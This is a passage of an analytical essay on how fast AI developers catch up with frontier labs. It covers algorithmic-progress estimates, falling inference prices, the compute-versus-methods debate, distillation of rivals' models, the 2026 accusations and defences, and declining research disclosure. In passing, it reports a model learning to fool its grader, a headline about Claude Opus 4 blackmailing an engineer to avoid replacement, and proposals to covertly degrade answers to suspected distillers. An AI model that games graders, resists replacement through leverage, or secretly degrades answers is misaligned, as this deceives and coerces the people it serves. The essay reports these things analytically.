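where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 100% and α describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. They fitted this equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, which put models that had never taken the same test on a single scale.

They then worked out how much capability extra compute buys when methods stay the same. For this they needed families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe, and they had enough data on only three, all of them generations of Meta's Llama. On average, capability rose by 0.168 for each increase of 1 in the natural logarithm of compute. Frontier models, meanwhile, were improving by 0.297 a year more than their growing compute could explain. A developer that wanted the same gain from compute alone would have needed

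e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much. So methods were cutting the compute needed for a given capability about sixfold a year.

The range around this estimate runs from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Most of the uncertainty comes from the Llama families. The first generation implies a rate of about 5 and the second about 4, but Llama 3.1 implies 20. This is because extra compute seemed to help the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the frontier's progress was attributed to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but had no strong reason to discard it. They also assume that methods save the same proportion of compute at every scale, which the Transformer experiments contradict.

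Costs may fall faster than this for developers who are catching up. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the least compute anyone needed to match an existing capability fell roughly 16- to 60-fold a year for models from 2023 to 2025.

A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that the post's result depends mostly on Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, two models whose developers are widely thought to have made up for weak methods with enormous amounts of compute. On this view, later models could match them with much less compute because the originals had used it inefficiently. The objection is a good one if the aim is to measure progress in the best methods. But a developer catching up with an inefficient leader does save that much compute, so the higher rate can be right in particular cases.

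### The price of using a model

Many followers never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. In *The Price of Progress* (2026), Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues calculated what it cost to run various models on three sets of test questions between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the amount of text each model processed by the lowest price on the market. To track the best deals, they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

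The price of reaching a given test score fell about 5- to 10-fold a year. It fell 5.3-fold on graduate-level science questions and 11.7-fold on competition mathematics. On programming tasks it fell 4.7-fold, but that estimate is based on 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

Some of this came from sellers cutting their margins. To exclude this effect, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models, which any hosting company can offer, so competition should keep their prices near cost. Those prices fell about 4.6-fold a year. Since the hardware cost of a given amount of computing fell by about 30% a year, better methods account for roughly a threefold fall a year. This figure is for running models, so it can't simply replace r, which is for training them, although a method that gets the same quality from a smaller model helps with both.

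Meanwhile, the cost of running the best model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, depending on the test. Frontier models have grown larger, and they write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so each answer takes more computing even as each word gets cheaper. On the science questions, performance improved only about half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running the test fixed. Holding the cost fixed made much less difference for mathematics and programming.

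So an actor with a small budget can soon afford last year's best model but may find this year's increasingly expensive to use. Prices also fell fastest for the newest and most expensive capabilities. On the science questions, they fell 31-fold a year for models in the top band of scores and 1.7-fold for those in the bottom band.

### Whether compute or methods moved the frontier

The falling cost of existing capabilities does not explain what produces new ones. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) tried to separate the contributions of compute and methods using 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to its training compute, release period and developer. They interpreted the effect of release period as progress shared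 by all developers, and the effect of developer as proprietary technique. They attributed the remaining variation to the individual models.

Ten times as much compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 69%. Shared progress over the period had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute. The first and last groups of models are about a year and a half apart, so this progress was equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year, close to the older estimate.

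Mertens and colleagues then broke down two comparisons. The first is between the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The second tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score 15% after correction for guessing. The table gives the contributions in log-odds. An increase of 0.79 has the same effect as ten times the compute.

| Source of the change | Best model | Smallest model scoring 15% |
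|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own technique | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

Increased compute accounts for more than the entire improvement at the frontier. The later of the two models used about 5,000 times as much compute as the earlier one, and compute's share of the best model's performance rose from 77% to 88%. The researchers base their statement that scale explains 80 to 90% of frontier performance on these shares.

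The smaller models show the access effect. The compute needed to reach a modest score of 15% fell 50-fold among major developers, and nearly 8,000-fold when small developers are included. Some of this reduction may come from how the researchers calculated compute. They used each model's own size and training data, which leaves out the compute used by any larger model that helped train it.

Developers also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. Microsoft got about 60 times as much out of each operation as small developers did, while DeepSeek got only 2.3 times as much. Even within one company, the more efficient models got about 41 times as much out of each operation as the less efficient ones, after allowing for release dates. DeepSeek, unlike Microsoft, has a reputation for efficiency, so these estimates may reflect which models each company built for tests of this kind as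 much as its general skill.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave nearly the opposite account of the frontier in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and outsiders have usually overestimated its training compute.

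His evidence includes pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost identical losses but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. Scores for three successive versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 with hardly any change in loss.

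The later models could have used more compute despite their equal losses, because reinforcement learning takes compute too. Kaplan's limit of 10²⁶ operations is better evidence of how much they used, because Anthropic has said that it includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*). In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the limit applies only to "most" models, so Anthropic's strongest may have used more.

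METR's inspection supports part of Kaplan's account. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluators found Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, at least on well-specified tasks. The evaluators "confidently" ruled out growth in training compute as the reason, and their best guess was that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research explained much of the speed-up. These findings concern only the speed-up, so they do not establish how much of the underlying progress came from methods.

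Much of the disagreement comes from which models each side counted. Mertens and colleagues left out reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, because they had no data on the compute these models use while answering. Kaplan sees the largest gains from methods in these models. When Mertens and colleagues added the ten excluded reasoning models, the frontier depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor.

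GPT-4.5 is the best model in Mertens and colleagues' data and their main example of what scale can do. In Kaplan's figures it has by far the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores only 137, below both o1 and o3. It is also inefficient in Mertens and colleagues' table, with a value of −1.3 for the individual model. OpenAI had built a very large model at about the time that a different method began to give better results.

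The compute figures are also a weak point. OpenAI has not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.5, and the researchers' value of about 4 × 10²⁷ operations depends on outside estimates. That value is 40 times the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. If outsiders overestimate the leaders' compute, statistical studies will wrongly attribute gains from methods to compute. Mertens and colleagues still found that scale dominated when they repeated their analysis without the estimated figures, but they had to drop several of the most important closed models.

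Scale was probably the main cause of progress at the frontier for models released before 2025. Kaplan's account seems closer to the truth for 2025 and 2026, certainly for Anthropic. But Anthropic may not be typical. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Discovering new methods also takes compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, treat algorithmic progress as partly a product of spending on compute, which implies that a slowdown in compute would eventually slow algorithmic progress too. Kaplan likewise calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

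### Ideas leak more easily than data centres

Training methods leak in the ways that Arrow described, but a data centre cannot be copied, and building one takes chips, electricity and a great deal of money. If frontier progress comes from compute, followers will stay behind for as long as they lack data centres, but if it comes from methods, a follower could catch up quite cheaply once it learned them.

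If a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would cost roughly $140 million. MiniMax spent that much on research compute in a year, and Z.ai spent more. Either company could pay for one run of the size that produced most of 2026's Claude models, but it would have nothing left for the experiments that come first.

This gives leaders a strong reason to guard their methods. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish defended the cuts to METR's report partly by arguing that publishing the causes of Anthropic's speed-up "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

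The lag formula can show what secrecy is worth. Suppose that the follower learns each new method d years after the leader and discovers none of its own. The lag becomes

T = (ln k + d × ln r) / ln(g × r).

The table uses k = 16 and g = 3 again, with rates of improvement from across the published range.

| Annual gain from methods (r) | Lag if the follower learns methods at once | Lag if it learns them six months late |
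|---|---|---|
| 1 (no progress) | 30 months | 30 months |
| 3 | 15 months | 18 months |
| 6 | 11.5 months | 15 months |
| 20 | 8 months | 12.5 months |
| 50 | 6.5 months | 11 months |

Faster progress in methods shortens the lag in both columns, because a follower that shares in that progress reaches the same capability sooner. But it also makes secrecy more valuable, since a six-month delay adds a fifth to the lag when r is 3 and about 70% when r is 50. So if Kaplan is right about the importance of methods, a leader's advantage depends more than it used to on its staff keeping those methods secret.

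Leaders can also copy from followers, and the firms with the most compute have produced many of the most important methods, including the Transformer and reasoning models. Even a follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need its own training run, which might take three months, while the leader moved further ahead.

The balance could shift towards the leaders as AI takes over more of the research. Finding new methods would then depend on how many copies of a strong model a firm can run, and the leaders have the strongest models and the most computing power to run them. Epoch AI expects this could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays the same.

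## Training on a rival's outputs

A developer that can't discover a leading rival's methods can still pay to use the rival's model and train its own model on the answers. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Developers routinely do this with their own models, for example to make a small, cheap version of a large one. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the terms of use of a rival's model, often through disguised accounts.

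### From prompts to a trained student

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described the original technique in 2015. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the student learns to reproduce the teacher's probabilities. Training reduces the quantity

loss = −Σ p(v) ln q(v),

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. Suppose the text so far is "we prove this by", and the teacher gives 70% to "induction" and 20% to "contradiction". The student learns both figures from a single example.

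A rival can't do this with a closed model, because customers don't see the full probabilities. The rival sees only that the teacher wrote "induction", so the loss reduces to −ln q("induction"). This is ordinary next-word training on text that another model wrote. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert suggests that "synthetic data" would be a better name for it.

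The developer first picks a skill that its model lacks and assembles prompts, which are questions or tasks that exercise that skill. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert puts the usual number of prompts at around a million and says that finding them is often the hardest part. Prompts that come with a program to check attempts are the most valuable, because the developer can reuse them in reinforcement learning.

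The developer then sends the prompts to the teacher model and stores the answers and, if available, the reasoning behind them, called the chain of thought. The reasoning is more useful for training than the answer, because a student model trained only on "x = 7" learns little about solving equations. Most leading developers now hide the full reasoning from customers, and much of the dispute over distillation concerns attempts to extract it.

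The developer then filters the teacher's answers. In mathematics and programming, it can keep only those that pass a check. It also removes text that is garbled, repetitive or in the wrong language. Fine-tuning the student on what remains makes it imitate the teacher's way of working, including some accidental habits. Lambert thinks this is why Chinese models sometimes produce text that identifies them as Claude.

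After training a student model on a rival's outputs, a developer still has to use reinforcement learning. At this stage the student must learn mainly from its own attempts, because another model's attempts don't show where the student goes wrong. Generating attempts takes most of the compute in reinforcement learning, so the developer needs many chips of its own, however much data it has bought.

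The first stage greatly reduces the number of attempts the second needs. Suppose a student solves a certain kind of problem once in 1,000 attempts, and the developer lets it try each problem 16 times. It will succeed at least once on 1 − 0.999¹⁶ of the problems, or about 1.6%, and training has no successes to reinforce on the rest. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, the student will succeed at least once on about 81% of the problems. A developer without a teacher could let the student try each problem 1,000 times and keep the rare successes, but that would take more than 60 times as many attempts and yield solutions to about 63% of the problems.

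### What a student gains

DeepSeek measured the benefit of training one model on another's outputs when it published R1 in January 2025. Its researchers prepared about 800,000 examples with R1's help, three-quarters of them reasoning problems, and fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on them, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. For comparison, they gave one of these models, a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion weights, more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning it on the examples. The table gives the scores from DeepSeek's paper.

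| Model | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | Programming (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B, reinforcement learning only | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |
| Qwen-32B, distilled from R1 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |

The distilled student came within 10 points of a teacher about twenty times its size and easily beat the same model trained without a teacher. A much smaller student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored only 28.9% in mathematics after training on the same examples, so a student must be large enough to make use of them.

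The same paper has the best evidence that a large model doesn't need a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero from its large V3 base model by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples. Its score on the mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0%, although its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Distillation helped the 32-billion-weight model far more than reinforcement learning did, since the smaller model's own attempts gave reinforcement learning less to build on.

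These tests all have answers that a computer can check, and DeepSeek had full access to the teacher. A rival using a closed model through its service has less access. Choosing a teacher is also hard, and some teachers make the student worse. The OpenThoughts project, which built a public set of 1.2 million reasoning examples in 2025, found that Alibaba's QwQ-32B was a better teacher than R1, although R1 scored higher on the tests. According to Lambert, open research projects have had great trouble updating their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers.

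Good reinforcement learning can also add a lot to a model that has already had plenty of it. The American company Cognition trained its programming model from Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cognition's model scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, the company's own test, against 30.1% for Moonshot's own coding version. The gains were smaller on the two other tests that Cognition reported, from 72.7% to 81.5% and from 73.5% to 77.8%.

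Safeguards transfer poorly to a model trained on another model's outputs. Some safeguards are separate filters that the provider runs around the original model, and nobody can copy those from its answers. A developer that keeps only helpful answers also discards the original model's refusals of dangerous requests. OpenAI adds in *Combatting adversarial distillation* that a new model trained on harmless programming work may pick up skills useful for attacking computers.

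### The accusations of 2026

OpenAI began complaining privately about distillation soon after R1's release. On February 12, 2026, it sent a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. OpenAI said that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions, and that employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters' questions, according to The News.

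Eleven days later, Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which gave the most detailed figures so far. Anthropic counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributed them to three Chinese firms.

| Firm | Exchanges | Share of the total | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 79% | Programming, use of software tools |
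| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 21% | Programming, tools, operating a computer, images |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and it says the firms bought access through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. It attributed the traffic to the firms using network addresses and other details of the requests, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff. Other companies had seen some of the same actors on their own services. Anthropic described this evidence but did not release the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

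Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The amount of training data depends on the length of the exchanges as well as their number. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, which gives MiniMax and Moonshot a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens. Olmo 3, an American open model he helped build, used about 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning. So the two firms collected enough to improve their models noticeably. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a few billion tokens at most, and Lambert expected them to have a negligible effect on its next model. DeepSeek also used Claude to grade answers, which could in principle supply the scores for reinforcement learning, but Lambert thought it did too little of this for it to be more than an experiment.

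Other American companies have made similar complaints. Google reported an attack involving 100,000 queries to its Gemini models, according to Lawfare. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, told the House committee that Elon Musk's xAI had also accused Chinese firms. In April the White House said in a memo that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" against American models. The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. DeepSeek had responded earlier to the charge about R1, in September 2025, when *Nature* published the R1 paper. Its researchers told reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that V3's training data included web pages with text from those models.

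After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, made a more specific claim. In a post quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026), he wrote that the government had "information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" to develop K3. CyberScoop noted that he did not explain how the government knew. The Treasury secretary and the trade representative made similar accusations. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, however, said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had distilled OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

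Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3 because there was too little time. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) was already writing about Fable 5 on June 10, and Moonshot released K3 on July 16. MiniMax's quick switch shows that a firm can start collecting outputs from a new model within a day. Five weeks was therefore long enough to gather data and use some of it in fine-tuning, but very short for the long round of reinforcement learning that normally follows. Kratsios could be right that Moonshot used Fable 5, even if it hardly affected K3, as Lambert thinks.

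### The agencies' advisory and DeepSeek's $5.6 million

In September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the cyber-defence agency CISA and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They also call distillation the core of these firms' strategy, the strongest claim yet about its importance. They infer its central role from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns.

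The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but several of those models came out after DeepSeek had released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. Claude Sonnet 4 was new in May 2025, when The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4 blackmailed an engineer after learning it might be replaced* covered its release, and GPT-5 came out that summer, as OpenAI's account of a joint safety exercise confirms. Claude 3.7, Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 and Grok 4 also came out after R1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, after the period the agencies describe had ended.

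Only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly a model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini" were available early enough to help train the original R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's two models, which the company kept updating under the same names during 2025. If so, the list could be good evidence about the updates. But it is poor evidence that distillation explains the original R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025. The case for that depends on OpenAI's models alone.

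DeepSeek's technical report on V3 says training took 2.788 million hours of chip time, or about $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The agencies call this cost misleading because it leaves out "the true cost of the data acquired through extensive malicious distillation". But most of the models on their list did not exist when DeepSeek calculated the figure.

Data of this kind is also fairly cheap. At 25,000 tokens per exchange and an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic later attributed to DeepSeek would cost about $56,000. The agencies might instead mean the money that American firms spent developing the teacher models. By that standard, almost every developer understates its costs, because they all build on research that others paid for.

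DeepSeek itself said that the $5.6 million covers only the final training run and excludes earlier research and experiments, which is a simpler reason the figure is misleading. Final runs used about 10% to 23% of research compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu studied. If V3 was similar, its full compute cost was roughly $25 million to $58 million, excluding salaries. The missing experiments probably add much more to the total than any payments for a rival's outputs.

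### How much the followers depend on it

Lambert's main argument against the agencies is that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning grows. Copying a better model's answers could greatly improve a developer's model when fine-tuning supplied most of the improvement after pretraining, but now it mostly helps a model start learning new skills. His example is a research-level physics test on which American models are far ahead. A Chinese laboratory could collect a frontier model's solutions to get started, but would then have "A TON of work" to do before its own model was competitive.

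Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes much the same case. He accepts that a teacher's examples give reinforcement learning a good start but thinks the big gains come afterwards. In his view, the main difficulties are building varied tasks that the model can't cheat on, making the automatic checks reliable, and keeping a large training system running properly, and a rival's answers help with none of these. He thinks developers rarely get stuck trying to get a first success from the model. A laboratory that lost its teacher could instead sample many attempts and train on the good ones, though this would take more compute.

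Millidge also disputes that Chinese laboratories are doing anything unusual. American developers pay companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor large sums for experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. He calls this distilling from humans. Models are a much cheaper source of such data, and his own company uses them too.

Kevin Xu, who writes the newsletter Interconnected, explains why some firms rely more than others on cheaper data from rivals' models. After visiting most of the leading Chinese laboratories, he concluded that China has no developed industry selling expert-written training data. One team told him it had tried Chinese suppliers and found the quality poor. Large technology companies can partly make up for this with data from their other businesses, such as ByteDance's video. Independent laboratories such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have no such source, and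 Xu thinks they distil out of something close to desperation.

Xu pointed out that Anthropic had named only independent laboratories. The September advisory weakens this part of his argument, because the agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025. Xu had allowed that big companies might distill rivals' models too, and he could still be right that they need it less. He and Millidge both think China has enough experts to build its own data industry and expect that cutting off American models would only slow some laboratories for a while.

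None of these people is neutral. Lambert builds open models, Millidge's employer distils, and the American companies want protection from cheaper rivals. The agencies may know things that the critics don't. Lambert based his token estimate on the traffic one provider detected and attributed, and he concedes that no outsider knows how much more there was, at Anthropic or elsewhere.

Still, copying large volumes of data doesn't show that a firm's models depend on it. The R1-Zero and Cognition results suggest that a competent developer can get most of its improvement from its own reinforcement learning, and Lambert considers the Chinese laboratories' reinforcement learning systems excellent. "Core" is therefore probably too strong a description of the copied data's role.

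However, distillation could do more to shorten a follower's lag than to improve its finished model. Leaders keep moving into new kinds of work, and each time a follower starts with a success rate near zero, where a teacher model's examples save the most compute. Lambert describes access to a rival's model as a pay-as-you-go way for a firm short of chips to get more computing power. A laboratory that can use distillation for every new skill may acquire each one sooner, even if later training accounts for most of its final score.

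The providers' new defences may offer a better test. If they have cut off most of the data, and distillation is the core of the Chinese strategy, Chinese models developed after the autumn of 2026 should fall further behind. If the gap changes little, that would support Lambert and Millidge's view. The result will be hard to interpret, though, because access to chips will change over the same period.

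### Defences and who pays for them

Providers try to prevent distillation at several points. Anthropic's first measures, in February 2026, included software to detect suspicious patterns in requests and accounts that act together. Thousands of variations on a prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts, are suspicious even if each one looks innocent on its own. Anthropic also tightened identity checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters had often exploited, and began sharing technical details with other developers and cloud companies. OpenAI and Google also take part in such cooperation, according to Built In's *America's Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft*.

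More recent defences focus on protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI ran automated attacks that tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. The attacks succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with new ones.

*Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), which Anthropic published on October 12, estimates from actual traffic that distillers now harvest 90% to 99% less data than before. Anthropic uses a two-stage automatic filter to look for requests that try to extract protected reasoning. It has also restricted how reasoning records can move between models, conversations and accounts. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026), Anthropic has closed tens of thousands of accounts, often within two hours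 of a campaign's start.

Anthropic made the estimate itself and can count only the extraction it detects. It acknowledges that no highly sophisticated and persistent attacker has yet tried to get past the full set of defences, and that it doesn't know how long the improvement will last. It also gave a recent example of what got through earlier, saying that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Z.ai did not immediately reply. A US government centre has since rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*.

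Anthropic says its defences have led it to turn away significant revenue and trillions of tokens of traffic. They also affect legitimate customers. By Anthropic's count, the classifier wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests. If those errors were spread evenly, a company whose software sends 50,000 requests a day could lose up to 50 of them. People who study how models reason probably have more requests blocked, because their requests look more like a distiller's. Since September 24 Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, so customers may pay for answers they never receive. Some developers have also had to rewrite software that worked before the new restrictions.

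Hiding a model's reasoning from rivals also hides it from customers, who can't see how the model reached its answer, and from researchers. Lambert recalls that some early research on reasoning relied on Gemini's visible steps before Google hid them.

A provider can also degrade its answers without telling the customer. Anthropic did something similar with Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's safeguards against distillation were visible, but Anthropic added hidden ones that made it less effective when customers used it to develop competing language models. Anthropic expected these to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After complaints, it apologised, and it now openly sends flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as WinBuzzer (2026) reported.

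Three months later the NSA, CISA and FBI recommended that American companies "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers. This would hurt a distiller more than a refusal does, since bad data could damage the model being trained before anyone noticed. It would also hurt a wrongly suspected customer more, because a customer who is refused can complain or use another model but may unknowingly build on a slightly worse answer.

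Lambert doubts that any of this can stop distillation completely while companies sell API access to their best models, and he expects no leading developer to stop selling it soon. Chinese laboratories may not need to distill Claude or GPT for much longer anyway, because the best open-weight models are now strong. A developer can download one, inspect its full reasoning and even train a new model to match its output probabilities, as Hinton, Vinyals and Dean first proposed.

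## Published methods, released weights, departing staff and theft

Distillation gives a follower samples of what a leader's model can do. Other channels carry the method behind the model, or the model itself.

### What a product reveals before any paper does

Most research ideas fail, so a laboratory can save money when a rival's product launch reveals which ones to rule out. Suppose a laboratory has ten plausible ways to improve its model, only one of which works, and testing each properly costs $20 million. If it tests them in random order until it finds the right one, it will run 5.5 tests on average and spend $110 million. If a rival's launch reveals enough to rule out eight of the ten, the average falls to 1.5 tests and $30 million. The launch also removes the fear that none of the ten works, which might have kept the laboratory from starting.

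Reasoning models are a well-documented case. On September 12, 2024, OpenAI announced o1, which solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed that the company had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through problems in a long chain of thought, and that scores rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each answer. It did not give detailed instructions for the training. OpenAI also hid the raw reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

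One group of academics began trying to reproduce o1 that same day, and *O1 Replication Journey* (2024) describes just under four weeks of their work. They fine-tuned models on 327 worked solutions that included mistakes and their corrections. These models scored about 8 points higher on a set of 500 mathematics problems than models trained on solutions without the mistakes.

The announcement still left much unexplained. The group had built its examples by searching through branching trees of possible solution steps, which turned out to be unnecessary. In a second report, it instead distilled o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, by prompting it to expand the summaries of its hidden reasoning. According to *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024), a review of early attempts to reproduce o1, a Qwen model trained this way beat OpenAI's o1-preview on AIME. But o1-mini also beat o1-preview on that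 test, so the Qwen model may not have surpassed the model it was distilled from.

DeepSeek (2024) released a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite, on November 20, 69 days after OpenAI announced o1-preview. The newsletter article *Reasoning Revealed* reported DeepSeek's figures, in which R1-Lite scored 52.5% on the AIME math exam and o1-preview scored 44.6%. In January 2025, DeepSeek released the full R1 with its weights and a paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describing how it was trained.

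The recipe relies on a form of reinforcement learning called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes 16 answers to each question, and a program rewards each answer for being correct and properly laid out. Each reward r then becomes an "advantage":

A = (r − mean) / standard deviation,

where the mean and standard deviation cover the 16 answers to that question. Suppose 4 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, ignoring the reward for layout. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, with limits on how far the model can change in one step. Since each answer competes only with others to the same question, DeepSeek didn't need a second large model to predict how well each answer should do,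 as the older standard method does.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version without worked examples, for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, with 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all. R1-Zero's final AIME score is 77.9% in the revised paper, up from 71.0% in the first version. DeepSeek also reported that a model can learn to fool another model that grades it, so it used fixed rules to check reasoning problems. This was useful to other groups that had been experimenting with models that graded each step of a solution.

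*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *Nature* version) concludes that the method mainly needs hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough compute. A small but competent laboratory could obtain the first two but not the compute.

DeepSeek released a competing preview about ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, and a public recipe after about four months. The evidence that o1 caused either is circumstantial. DeepSeek had described GRPO in a mathematics paper early in 2024, before o1, and might have arrived at R1 anyway. OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek distilled its models, which could also explain some of the speed, although OpenAI had hidden the reasoning that would have been most useful for this. The o1 announcement probably helped most by persuading DeepSeek to spend heavily on an approach it already had.

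### How much the leaders still publish

Large technology companies once attracted academics by promising that they could keep publishing. By early 2024 the top AI firms were asking employees to keep results secret and in some cases to stop publishing, according to Semafor's *Tech companies go dark about AI advances*. *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code, number of weights, amount of data or length of training for several of their largest systems.

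*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and companies were most secretive about training data and compute. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The index changed its criteria between the two editions and added four companies, all of which scored in the bottom half, so the real decline in the average was probably smaller than 18 points.

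*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found a similar change in papers from five AI conferences between 2014 and 2024. The share with an author from industry peaked between 2018 and 2021 and has since fallen. The remaining industry papers document their methods better than earlier ones did. Companies may now publish mainly work that no longer gives them an edge. A *Science* article quoted by the blog Roughly Daily reports that the top AI start-ups barely publish.

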